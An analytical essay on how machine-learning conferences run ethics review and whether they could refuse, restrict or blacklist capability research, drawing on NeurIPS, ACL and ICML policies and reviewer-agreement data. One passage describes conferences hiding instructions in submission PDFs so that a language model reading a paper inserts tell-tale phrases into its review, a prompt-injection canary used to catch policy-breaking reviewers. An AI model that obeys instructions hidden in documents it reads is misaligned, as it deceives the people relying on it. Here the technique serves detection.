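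Reviewers as well as program chairs can keep a paper out over ethics. Under the scoring rules, a paper with unaddressed ethical considerations can't receive either of the two highest overall scores, and such considerations are one of the examples given for the lowest score. A paper can therefore fail in ordinary review because it doesn't address a serious danger. When the problem is already clear, NeurIPS tells reviewers to take it to the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review. Its examples include a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and a paper that doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method. Reviewers may treat that omission like any other fixable flaw, by asking for a revision or by rejecting the paper and suggesting another conference.

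Reviewers can more easily penalize a paper for failing to discuss misuse than for being open to misuse. An author who describes the danger has answered the objection, and reviewers are instructed to reward that honesty.

NeurIPS has given different accounts of who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues reserved that decision for the program chairs. The 2023 guidelines gave it exclusively to area chairs, acting on recommendations from ethics reviewers. The 2026 handbook names the program chairs again, but the call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) gives the power to the program committee, which also includes reviewers and area chairs. These differences may matter little while rejections are rare and uncontroversial, but they would matter a great deal if authors wanted to contest a decision to block an important capability paper.

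Ethics reviewers also work under tight limits. This year the conference asked each of them to review up to five papers, mainly between July 6 and July 20, two months after authors submitted. The conference described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When past committees rejected papers for gross violations, they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The kind of safety review that some people propose would need the power to reject a paper that no revision could make safe.

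The way the process handles disclosure would suit such a review. NeurIPS does not publicly label papers that reviewers have flagged, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This seems sensible given the attention that OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 drew.

The handbook also gives NeurIPS the right to investigate a paper after publication and withdraw its published status. These are the strongest powers the conference claims, but an author who read only its standalone page for the code would miss them, because that page mentions only the right to reject work that violates the code.

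### ACL and its shared reviewing service

Research on language mostly goes through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which reviews a paper before a particular conference decides whether to accept it. ARR's ethical standard is the ACL code, and ARR's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language processing. NeurIPS has no such test. ARR's test compares a paper with what the field normally does, and much of the field works on making language models more capable. On a natural reading, then, a typical capability paper raises no substantial issue, however much it contributes to progress. The guidelines add that norms evolve, so the test could cover such a paper without being reworded if researchers came to regard the work as unacceptable.

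Under the guidelines, ethics reviewers should connect each problem to the ACL code, suggest how the authors could address it, and avoid relying on one country's laws. The guidelines' examples of dual-use problems concern authors who fail to consider harmful applications or discuss ways to reduce the harm. One sample review deals with a system that could reveal, rightly or wrongly, that particular people are gay or transgender. The imagined reviewer sees no way to avoid the danger and concludes that the authors' best option is to promise not to release their model, data and code, but doesn't ask them to withhold the paper.

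ACL Rolling Review (ARR) also uses a checklist, largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS one. It asks authors whether they have discussed the risks of their work, including disinformation, surveillance and attacks on other systems. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and an honest answer that reveals a risk is not in itself a reason to reject the paper. However, authors who systematically leave out both the relevant sections and any justification face desk rejection.

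According to the ARR checklist, many papers will be foundational and not tied to any particular application. The checklist also suggests ways to reduce risk, such as restricting access to models, publishing defences alongside attacks, and making language technology more efficient and accessible. The last suggestion may be good advice about energy use or who benefits, but work on more efficient methods is also capability research, which someone trying to slow AI progress would consider a danger.

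*ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) narrows the process further, warning that unnecessary flags burden reviewers and may hold back valuable research. A possible dual use or a sensitive field, such as medicine or law, is not enough by itself to call for a full ethics review. Reviewers should look at what the authors did and what precautions they took. Reviewers would therefore have to find something wrong with a particular paper, so this approach is poorly suited to restricting a whole category of research.

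ACL Rolling Review reserves the right to reject papers whose authors have violated the code or inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns. Under ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference, an ethics committee made recommendations and the program chairs made the final decision. The chairs could also accept a paper on condition that its authors resolve the problem. The current arrangement looks similar, since ethics chairs are responsible for sending recommendations to program chairs under ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*.

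ACL has been more explicit than NeurIPS that ordinary reviewers share this responsibility. Its *Ethical review recommendations* say that an ethics committee should not discourage reviewers or area chairs from deciding to reject a paper over ethics. The question came up when an area chair did so during regular review and the program chairs asked the ethics chairs for their view. According to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, the ethics chairs deferred to the area chair because they did not want to set a precedent that only a formal ethics review could lead to rejection. Letting reviewers and area chairs act on ethical concerns makes enforcement easier because it requires fewer specialists, but it also gives more weight to the judgement of whoever happens to handle the paper.

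### General capability and the rules of other venues

Venues borrow heavily from one another's rules. The NeurIPS checklist drew on questions from an ACL-affiliated conference, and ARR then adapted the NeurIPS version. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine-learning conference, is inspired by ICLR's code of ethics, which drew on earlier codes. A gap in one venue's rules may therefore appear in others', and a new clause at one large conference could spread the same way.

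The NeurIPS handbook and ARR's checklist and ethics guidelines clearly lack a capability rule, but this borrowing is not enough to show that every venue lacks one. ACL also has a separate publication policy, which covers what kind of content is suitable for ACL papers, according to Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*. ICML and ICLR have their own ethics rules, and journals can set policies on dual-use research without following the conferences. The NeurIPS and ARR texts don't settle whether any of these would refuse a paper merely for advancing general capability, so that question remains open here.

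The NeurIPS texts help explain why such a rule would be hard to fit into ethics review. In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS observed that most papers present general-purpose methods, while ethical concerns are easier to see in a finished application. It added that real-world effects often come from many papers together, which makes it difficult to blame any one of them. NeurIPS did not offer this as an argument for exempting capability research, but reviewers who judge whether a particular paper is harmful will have trouble with research whose supposed danger comes from many papers combined.

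The method from the earlier example, which halves the cost of training a language model, has no primary goal of harm, breaks no licence and exposes no flaw in anyone's system. A reviewer could raise its environmental impact, but the authors would reply that it saves energy per model. The 2023 guidelines also asked reviewers to consider effects on people's livelihoods, including through automation, which fits general AI progress better than most of the other questions. But this was still a prompt for discussion, and the authors could have answered it with a paragraph about jobs.

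A reviewer who believes that advanced AI could kill large numbers of people might appeal to the 2026 safety clause, which covers foreseeable injury and death through side effects as well as misuse. The argument has some basis, since the clause isn't limited to immediate harm. But authors can comply by considering such situations, and the clause's only outright ban concerns weapons. Authors who discussed the possibility of mass deaths and judged it remote would have complied. To reject their paper anyway, the program chairs would have to treat ordinary progress in the field as an extreme ethical case, which the code doesn't define.

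## How could a venue refuse, review or blacklist capability work?

A conference that wanted to restrict capability research would need new rules, because current ethics codes allow nearly all of it. The table lists the options from mildest (asking authors for an extra paragraph) to harshest (barring them permanently). Some entries come from current practice or published proposals, and the rest are inferences about how a venue would probably act.

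| Mechanism | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every submission, or every large advance | Ordinary reviewers | The normal author response | Vague text, or playing down the result |
| Safety review | A reviewer's flag or a high risk score | An expert panel, then the program chairs | A second look by other experts | Leaving risks out of the paper |
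| Conditional acceptance | A good paper with a danger that authors can reduce | Program chairs | Negotiation over the condition | Posting the full version elsewhere |
| Withheld details | One component carries most of the danger | A confidential panel | A rebuttal on what needs protection | Leaks, or rebuilding the missing part |
| Exclusion from the call for papers | A topic on a published list | Organisers write the list and chairs apply it | Often none | Relabelling the work |
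| Ban | Breaking one of the rules above | The venue's board | A grievance committee | Leaving a name off the paper |

To compare them, suppose that a doctoral student, her supervisor and a researcher at a frontier lab found the method from the earlier example, which halves the cost of training a language model. They tested it on models small enough for a university to train, and they want to present it at NeurIPS. This half-cost paper and everything that happens to it below are invented.

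### Disclosure

The mildest option is to review how well authors discuss the consequences of their work, without stopping anyone from publishing. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommended this in its 2021 white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Reviewers would judge the discussion much as they already judge the discussion of earlier research, but would not decide at this stage whether the danger justified refusing the paper. A major advance would need a substantial discussion, while a small one could cite somebody else's. The white paper also encouraged authors to report how much computing power they had used, partly because this indicates how much an attacker would need to train a similar model.

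Researchers with a method that halves training costs would probably need only an afternoon to report their computing budget and write a page about the effects of cheaper training. A reviewer who found the page thin could lower the paper's score, and the authors could reply during the response period. It is hard to say what a good page would contain. The Partnership on AI gave a new gradient-descent technique (a new version of the basic procedure for training neural networks) as an example of work so far from any application that its possible consequences are too numerous to trace.

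The white paper warned that tying the duty to the size of the advance could tempt authors to play down their results. That temptation would probably be weak at NeurIPS, because reviewers also score significance. Authors who hid that they had halved the cost of training would avoid writing an extra page, but their paper would quite possibly be rejected as a result.

A more serious problem is that authors would have a reason to leave out the worst risks if the venue used the discussion to decide what to reject. The white paper strongly cautioned against relying only on what authors say about their own work. The Partnership on AI has also raised the idea of a risk statement that authors must submit but the venue does not publish. Keeping the statement private would avoid giving criminals ideas, but it would not reassure an author who fears rejection.

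### Safety review by level of risk

In its second recommendation to venues, the Partnership on AI white paper proposed a separate review for papers that are good enough to accept but seem to pose a significant risk. Experts from several disciplines would do the review, because judging danger takes different skills from judging science. They would first look for a way to publish the paper in some form. The white paper left each venue to decide who has the final say, and acknowledged that the field does not agree on what counts as risky research.

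It also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratory work. Work might go into a higher level if it makes some activity vastly more scalable, departs radically from common designs, or lets a machine impersonate people. The half-cost paper fits none of these descriptions well. Halving a cost is useful but probably doesn't make an activity vastly more scalable, and the resulting model is an ordinary one. A panel that put the paper in a high level would have to do the same with much of the field's work on efficiency.

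The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that venues calculate a risk score for each paper. The venue would list risks and weight each by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by the risk's weight, and add up the results. If the average of the reviewers' totals exceeded a fixed threshold, the venue could reject the paper at once, send it to outside experts, or publish it under much stricter requirements.

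The Institute gave no weights or threshold, so the numbers below are made up. They show how three reviewers might rate the half-cost paper.

| Risk | Weight | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks on computer systems | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| People losing control of advanced AI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 0 | 12 | 48 |

The average is 20, so the paper fails with a threshold of 18, although one reviewer saw no risk. If the third reviewer had rated loss of control at 2 instead of 3, the average would have been 16.7 and the paper would have passed. A tool for faking video might get the maximum rating for disinformation from all three reviewers and zero for every other risk, which gives an average of 15. With these weights, the scheme would restrict research on cheaper training and allow the video tool. That might satisfy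 someone who wants to slow AI progress, but not someone who wants to prevent misuse.

The formula has deeper problems than the choice of numbers. Reviewers rate how likely a harm is, not how much the paper adds to its likelihood, so a trivial paper on a frightening subject can score as high as a breakthrough. The score also leaves out benefits. The Institute advised venues to track false positives and adjust the system, but a venue that rejects a paper will rarely find out whether publishing it would have hurt anyone.

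The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, so that outsiders could check for bias against particular groups of authors. The list would give authors some basis for an appeal, but it would also draw attention to the papers, which could be a serious problem for work that criminals can use. In the case of the half-cost paper, every other developer would learn from the entry that training at half the cost is possible. Authors who expected a high score could write the paper to suggest fewer risks, or try a different conference. The Institute suggested that authors say where they had submitted the same idea before and why it was rejected, which would make switching conferences harder if other conferences cooperated.

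### Conditional acceptance

Program chairs could conditionally accept a paper they like but worry about, as ACL's chairs have been able to do over ethical problems. Many of the conditions would concern timing. The Partnership on AI distinguishes several kinds of delay that authors might choose, and a venue could require any of them. Authors might have to wait until safeguards exist, publish on a date announced in advance, or hold the work until an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing.

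The half-cost paper has no obvious safeguard to wait for, so a fixed delay would help only someone who wants to slow progress. Delaying it until a rival paper appears is a more interesting option. A conference might notice a rival early because competing papers arrive in the same reviewing system. Its confidentiality rules would have to let the program chairs use what they saw there.

Researchers who delay publication can lose credit for a discovery. The Partnership on AI describes a researcher who holds back a result out of concern about misuse and has no way to register the insight without publishing it in full. A venue could fix much of this by accepting the paper, recording the date and publishing it later. A student could then list the paper on her CV, and she would lose less by obeying the rule.

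But the condition would probably come too late. Authors can post a preprint before they submit in May, and the chairs do not decide until late September. To make a delay work, the venue would have to forbid preprints of papers it might restrict before anyone has decided which papers those are. It could ban preprints of every submission, which would drastically change how the field works, or ask authors to judge whether their own paper is dangerous. An author who dislikes the condition could also withdraw the paper, which NeurIPS allows at any point during review, and send it to the next conference.

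### Withheld details and controlled access

A venue could also publish only part of the work. The Partnership on AI's white paper mentions removing dangerous passages and giving code only to vetted people. The Partnership points out that anyone can claim to be working on a defence, that checking such claims takes resources, and that the checkers may be accused of gatekeeping. It also describes a hypothetical student who reconstructs a whole system from the parts its makers thought safe to publish.

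The most detailed plan for controlled access comes from *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, in which Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS should demand better evidence when authors claim that a very capable model is safe. They do not propose a ban on capability papers. They object that companies publish reassuring conclusions but withhold the test questions, scoring rules and other material that outsiders would need to check them. The plan would therefore increase what authors disclose, at least to a few people, but a venue could use the same procedures to limit disclosure.

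Under the plan, authors list every safety claim in the paper and choose a level of disclosure for each.

| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may then claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Everything needed to repeat the test | The full claim |
| Controlled | Release is risky but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel, and a public summary | A strong claim with stated limits |
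| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Background information only, which cannot justify releasing a model |

A claim falls under the plan if it is likely to inform public decisions about a highly capable model. One criterion is whether training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. To stop authors from avoiding the rule with a smaller but dangerous model, Vishwarupe and colleagues also cover any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as self-replication or help with making biological weapons, even if the paper reports that the tests found nothing.

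Five to seven people without close ties to the labs would sit on the panel, and outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes would host the sensitive material. The panel would not learn the authors' names. Authors who chose the wrong level would first be asked to revise. If they refused, the area chair would treat the claim as weaker in the summary, and authors who had claimed secrecy in bad faith would face desk rejection. They could appeal through NeurIPS's existing process, with one extra round to argue about the level.

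Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with a panel that reviews at most five papers a year, with 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each. If a capability rule sent even 1% of NeurIPS's main-track submissions for 2025, about 216 papers, to such a panel, the reviews would take roughly 8,600 to 13,000 hours. They suggest a lighter review by one expert for less sensitive material. That would help, but a venue would still have to find the experts.

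Their plan would not cover the half-cost paper. A statement that a method halves training cost is a claim about performance, and the plan covers such claims only when authors use them to argue that a powerful model is safe enough. If the authors added that their method made a company's next model safe to release, they would need evidence for that sentence, but the method itself would still be published.

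A venue could still try controlled access on the half-cost paper by having a panel check the method and publishing only the result. Hardly anything useful would be left, because the method is the contribution, and the announcement would encourage competitors to look for it. Meanwhile, the third author's employer could keep using the method, and secrecy would give that company an advantage over everyone else. The Partnership on AI lists a similar danger, that a company protects its intellectual property in the name of responsible publication. Controlled access works better for a paper whose danger lies in something that can be withheld separately, such as a collection of working attacks.

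### Exclusion from the call for papers

NeurIPS could extend its refusal of research on more lethal weapons by stating in its call for papers that it no longer accepts work whose main result is cheaper or more powerful training. Authors would know the rule before they wrote the paper, and chairs could desk-reject submissions that broke it without finding three reviewers. The rule would also be easier to apply consistently than a risk score if it described the excluded work in terms a chair could check by reading the paper.

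A paper's visible features are poor indicators of its danger. A limit based on computing power is easy to state, but researchers who halved the cost of training in experiments on small models would fall well below any limit aimed at the frontier. A rule based on subject would cover them, but they might avoid it by accurately describing their paper as a method for low-carbon training. The chairs could respond by excluding all work on efficient training, but they would then lose papers that help hospitals or poorer universities use models they could not otherwise afford.

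A venue would need a way to resolve disputes about such cases. In 2025 the chairs of NeurIPS's new track for position papers checked each desk rejection in two independent passes, but still considered a public appeals process because their criteria were more subjective than authors were used to. Excluding capability research would involve similar judgements on a much larger track, about papers that matter more to their authors' careers.

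The Montreal AI Ethics Institute worried that strict rules could create a "black market" in which rejected work circulates without criticism, but thought that most researchers needed recognised publications too much to take part. If a venue rejected the half-cost paper, its authors would post it openly on arXiv, where most of their readers would have found it anyway.

### Bans and the penalties they could build on

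Blacklisting differs from refusing or reviewing a single paper because it also applies to a person's later papers. No venue rule described here bars anyone for doing capability research. But NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) already sets out most of the procedure the conference would need to do so. The policy mainly targets research misconduct, especially collusion, in which authors and reviewers secretly agree to raise or lower a paper's scores.

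At NeurIPS, the program chairs, or someone they appoint, investigate a case and recommend a penalty. The board of directors then decides by majority vote and can make the penalty lighter or heavier. The accused person can appeal to an ethics and grievance committee before the penalty takes effect. Penalties include a warning, expulsion from a conference without a refund, and temporary or permanent suspension from submitting or reviewing. NeurIPS can also report the incident to the person's employer, university or funders.

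The policy lets NeurIPS share the names and employers of authors and reviewers, along with papers and reviews, with ICLR, ICML and the OpenReview platform. The other organisations view the information on a secure server and must agree not to copy it. The sharing supports joint investigations, but each conference still makes its own decisions. To create a shared blacklist, the conferences would also have to agree to honour one another's bans.

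A frontier lab researcher might not avoid a venue's restrictions by leaving their name off a paper. If NeurIPS believes that someone contributed but went unlisted to avoid detection, it can treat that person as an author.

Decisions are faster while reviewing is under way. Under the NeurIPS handbook for 2026, the program chairs can reject all the current papers of people they find to have colluded or plagiarised. The accused can respond, but the chairs' decision is final because time is short. NeurIPS can impose similar penalties for breaches of its code of ethics, and can also withdraw a paper's published status. This suggests that NeurIPS would not need a new system of punishment for capability research, because it could add a clause to the code and apply the existing penalties to anyone who broke it.

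However, such a clause would conflict with the integrity policy, which rejects evaluation on "any ground other than scientific and academic merit", because a capability restriction is such a ground. The ethics code already makes rare exceptions, but a restriction that covered a large part of the programme would force the board to say which principle takes priority.

NeurIPS also discourages authors from using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them, and it keeps a list of known cases. A venue could keep a similar list of training methods that papers should not build on, with an exception for safety research. But a dataset is withdrawn by its own creators, and nobody has the same authority over a training method. The venue would also have to decide whether a listing still applied to a method that had been slightly altered and renamed.

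Banning institutions would go further than any of this. The integrity policy punishes individual authors and reviewers, and NeurIPS's only general rule on excluding institutions concerns US sanctions. A ban on a frontier lab would also exclude employees who work on fairness or medicine. Some employees could easily avoid the ban by submitting under a university affiliation, since many AI researchers hold university and company posts at the same time. NeurIPS could check for this because it requires authors to list every recent affiliation, including part-time consulting, in their OpenReview profiles to identify conflicts of interest.

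### How venues have used penalties recently

Conferences enforce rules against large numbers of people. The biggest recent case was at ICML in 2026, where reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned any use of language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the conference, explains that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the strict one.

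The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. Human readers would not see it, but a language model would be instructed to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. After a person checked every flagged case, the organisers found that reviewers under the strict policy had used a model in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

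ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", who review for the conference in connection with their own submissions. The rejections applied to any co-authors too, whether or not they knew about the reviews. Another 108 reviewers broke the rule but were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission, so ICML had no paper of theirs to reject in this way.

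Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They admitted that the hidden instructions were easy to avoid and caught only careless people. NeurIPS has used hidden instructions as well, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Atito, a researcher who found one in her own submission, called them a poor mechanism that would not solve the bigger problems of peer review.

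Conferences also threaten to reject the papers of negligent reviewers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by a reviewer or area chair who misses deadlines without warning or writes poor reviews, and NeurIPS reserves a similar penalty for gross negligence as a last resort. ICLR announced for its 2026 meeting that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could lose their own submissions. It was also desk-rejecting papers that contained invented references or made heavy use of language models without disclosing it. ICLR used detection software only to find suspicious cases, and acted when an area chair or senior area chair identified concrete evidence.

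The chairs of NeurIPS's position-paper track relied more heavily on software when they rejected 178 papers this year for machine-written text. NeurIPS (2026) explained that a detector called Pangram divided each paper into blocks and reported the share that seemed machine-written. A score of 90% or more meant rejection without the usual right of appeal. The threshold fell to 80% for some authors with several suspect papers, and to 50% for those who had denied using AI or had not declared it. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without such evidence against them. Their authors could avoid rejection by producing a version history showing that the ideas came first and the machine's edits later. The chairs made authors responsible for proving this, arguing that the community should not bear the burden of making finer distinctions.

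### Why dangerous capability is harder to define

These rules concern facts about what has already happened, such as whether a reference exists or whether a reviewer used a language model. ICML could therefore punish people without assessing the quality of their reviews or their intentions. Rejecting the half-cost paper as dangerous would require predicting what other people will do with it, and people who agree about every fact in the paper could still disagree about that prediction.

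Machine-written text is the least clear of these breaches, but the chairs could still check their judgement against papers they knew people had written. They ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT came out, and none scored as high as 50%. A safety panel would have no similar set of papers known to be harmless, because a paper that has caused no harm so far may cause some later.

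When NeurIPS reduced the blocks of text from the default 250 to 350 words to about 100, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs chose the smaller blocks to avoid exaggerating how much text was machine-written. If one setting can change the result that much when the question is who wrote a text, the weights in a risk formula are unlikely to be more reliable.

People who agree that a paper broke the rules may also disagree about the punishment. After people found invented references in NeurIPS papers, *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, asked whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. The post took the NeurIPS board's statement as a sign that the conference's leaders were unsure.

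A venue could avoid part of the problem by punishing authors for misconduct instead of for dangerous research. Authors could promise at submission to report their computing budget truthfully, answer a safety panel's questions, and keep the paper offline while the panel considers it. ICML's *LLM Policy* similarly treats breaking the assigned policy as a violation of academic integrity, regardless of the review's quality. If the half-cost authors posted their paper during the hold, the program chairs could prove the violation from the preprint's date alone. They could then reject the paper and ask the board to suspend all three authors. But the authors could also withdraw the paper first and post it the next day without breaking their promise.

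## Can reviewers tell which papers to restrict?

Reviewers probably can't tell with much consistency, judging by ethics review, the closest existing process to a safety review. In 2021 NeurIPS gave the same 882 papers to two independent committees. Together the committees flagged 42 for ethical concerns, but they agreed on only three. The reviewers were looking for problems such as missing consent and biased data, so the result applies only partly to dangerous capabilities, but it is the best measurement available as a starting point.

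### The 2021 ethics review

Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 could flag a paper by ticking a box and choosing an area of concern from a list. They flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, according to Bengio and colleagues. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, but more than one reviewer flagged the same paper in only eight cases. Random ticking at the same overall rate would have produced two or three such cases. Reviewers were therefore responding to something in the papers, but a paper's other reviewers usually missed it or thought it not worth raising.

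The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and tried to give every flagged paper two of them. 202 papers got two ethics reviews and 48 got one. Most of these reviews asked only for changes, often a fuller discussion of the problem. The program chairs accepted eight papers on condition of specific changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten papers there, and the conference rejected one partly over ethics.

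Ethics flags may keep out more papers than the formal rejections show. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, against 25.6% of all submissions. At the general rate, about 68 of the 265 flagged papers would have been accepted, but only about 42 were. A formal ethics decision accounts for just one paper of that difference. Some reviewers flagged papers because they found the results badly presented, so weak papers probably explain part of the gap. But a flag may also have made a committee less willing to accept a paper, and nobody would have recorded that as a rejection on ethical grounds.

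The specialists disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% and split on another 26%, going by the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give. Two people answering at random, with the same overall share of yes and no, would have split on about half. The specialists disagreed more often, on roughly 35% of papers, about whether authors had adequately acknowledged a problem, even though the process mostly asks authors to do just that.

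### Two committees, the same papers

The test with two committees was part of a larger experiment on scientific judgement. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe picking 10% of submissions at random and giving each paper's two copies separate reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. The committees did not know about the experiment. After early withdrawals and desk rejections, 882 papers remained.

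Of 882 papers, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22. If both had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 of a paper (23 × 22 / 882). The actual overlap was three, and an overlap at least that large would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time.

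The same 882 papers can be used to compare ethics flags with decisions about scientific merit. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") or extra prominence ("spotlights"), and these selections are about as rare as ethics flags. In the table, a disagreement is a paper that only one of the two committees chose.

| Decision | One committee | The other | Both | Both, by chance | Reduction in disagreement compared with chance |
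|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 206 | 195 | 99 | 46 | 35% |
| Oral or spotlight | 29 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Ethics flag | 23 | 22 | 3 | 0.6 | 11% |

Committees agreed much better on which papers to accept than on which to flag, but they still disagreed on whether to accept 203 papers, or 23%. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers and left about 87% of the flagged ones unflagged.

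However, committees were no better at agreeing on the best papers than on the ethically doubtful ones. This suggests that much of the disagreement over flags arises because flags are rare, not because reviewers are especially bad at judging ethics. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, and a process that tries to pick out the worst 3% would probably have the same problem.

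Some of the disagreement may have no right answer. In a companion survey, co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, though they knew the work far better than any reviewer. People who have studied a paper equally carefully could easily disagree about how dangerous it is.

### How many papers deserved a flag?

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate a fish population from the overlap between two catches, gives a rough idea of how many papers both committees missed. One committee flagged 3 of the 22 papers that the other flagged, so it seems to catch about 3 in 22 of the papers worth flagging. If its own 23 flags are 3/22 of all the papers worth flagging, the total is 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169. That would be 19% of the sample, and about 1,750 papers across the conference instead of 265.

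This estimate is unreliable, mainly because many flags were false positives. Two committees will seldom make the same baseless complaint, so false positives lengthen both lists without adding much to the overlap, which inflates the estimate. Suppose the three shared flags were all sound, but 35% of the flags in each list were baseless, which is the share of papers where both ethics reviewers saw no issue. The lists shrink to about 15 and 14 papers, and the estimate falls from 169 to about 70. If half of the flags were baseless, it falls to 42.

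The overlap is also tiny. The original estimate would have been 253 with two papers in common and 127 with four. The method also errs in the other direction, making the estimate too low, because it assumes that every problem is equally easy to spot. Both committees are more likely to notice a paper on generating faces than one with a subtle flaw in how it gathered data. They can both miss the subtle cases, which then don't appear in the overlap.

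I would not put weight on any of these totals, but they do show that reviewers could have missed more problems than they found. Bengio and colleagues have direct evidence that reviewers missed some. Late in the process, the chairs searched submissions for certain terms and found papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn, along with papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices.

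### Flags and rejections in other years

Accounts of NeurIPS 2020 conflict over whether papers were rejected on ethical grounds. VentureBeat reported in *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) that reviewers rejected four papers for this reason. Shevlane gives the same number, out of 13 papers that went through ethics review, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation based partly on interviews with AI researchers. But Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021.

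The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers supports the first account, since it allowed rejection for ethical problems. NeurIPS ruled out only rejections based solely on the impact section, and Liu and colleagues seem to have treated the two rules as one.

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Papers with ethical concerns | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reached ethics reviewers | 4 rejected |
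| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 flagged (2.9%) | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 (both tracks) | 10,858 | 474 flagged (4.4%) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 datasets papers |
| 2023 (both tracks) | 13,321 | 502 flagged (3.8%) | None given |

The 2020 figure is so low partly because a paper had to pass several filters to reach the ethics reviewers. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), the area chair first had to share the reviewer's concern, and the organisers sent on only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted. Nearly a third of the papers that passed these filters were rejected, compared with fewer than one in 200 flagged papers the next year. The organisers' aims had also changed from keeping harmful papers out to teaching authors, so the drop doesn't show that the research improved.

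NeurIPS (2023) reports 362 flags in the main track and 112 in the datasets track for 2022. Luccioni and colleagues, writing a year earlier, counted 419 and 81. Neither account explains the difference. On either count, reviewers flagged datasets papers at several times the main-track rate, probably because consent, privacy and copyright are easier to ask about when a paper presents a dataset. Reviewers have much less to object to in a paper about a general training method.

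The 2023 chairs took the lower overall rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A change to the form could explain much of the main-track decline. In 2022 reviewers had flagged 80 main-track papers without naming any area of concern, and from 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. Flags for discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 47 to 122 over the same period, more likely because reviewers who had to pick a category picked a familiar one than because research became so much more biased in a year.

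### What authors wrote about risk

Reviewers depend partly on authors to tell them what could go wrong. Shevlane cites figures showing that when NeurIPS required an impact statement in 2020, about 90% of papers included one instead of declaring the question inapplicable, and the average statement was about seven sentences long. Not everyone took the requirement seriously, and he quotes a researcher who told a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

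Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the 2020 statements and grouped the themes, including how authors expressed the consequences of their work. Liu and colleagues followed this up for 2021, when the statement had become optional. They searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact", found a discussion in 768 (32.9%), and read a random sample of 231 in detail.

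Authors in that sample repeatedly named the same few harms, chiefly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. One mentioned biochemical weapons. About 14% wrote about malicious users, often implying that authors could do nothing about them. Although the conference had asked about negative effects, 36% discussed positive ones, and some discussed nothing else. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and 2% had carried one out. Others left the problem to practitioners or future work, or said their paper was no worse than the rest of its subfield.

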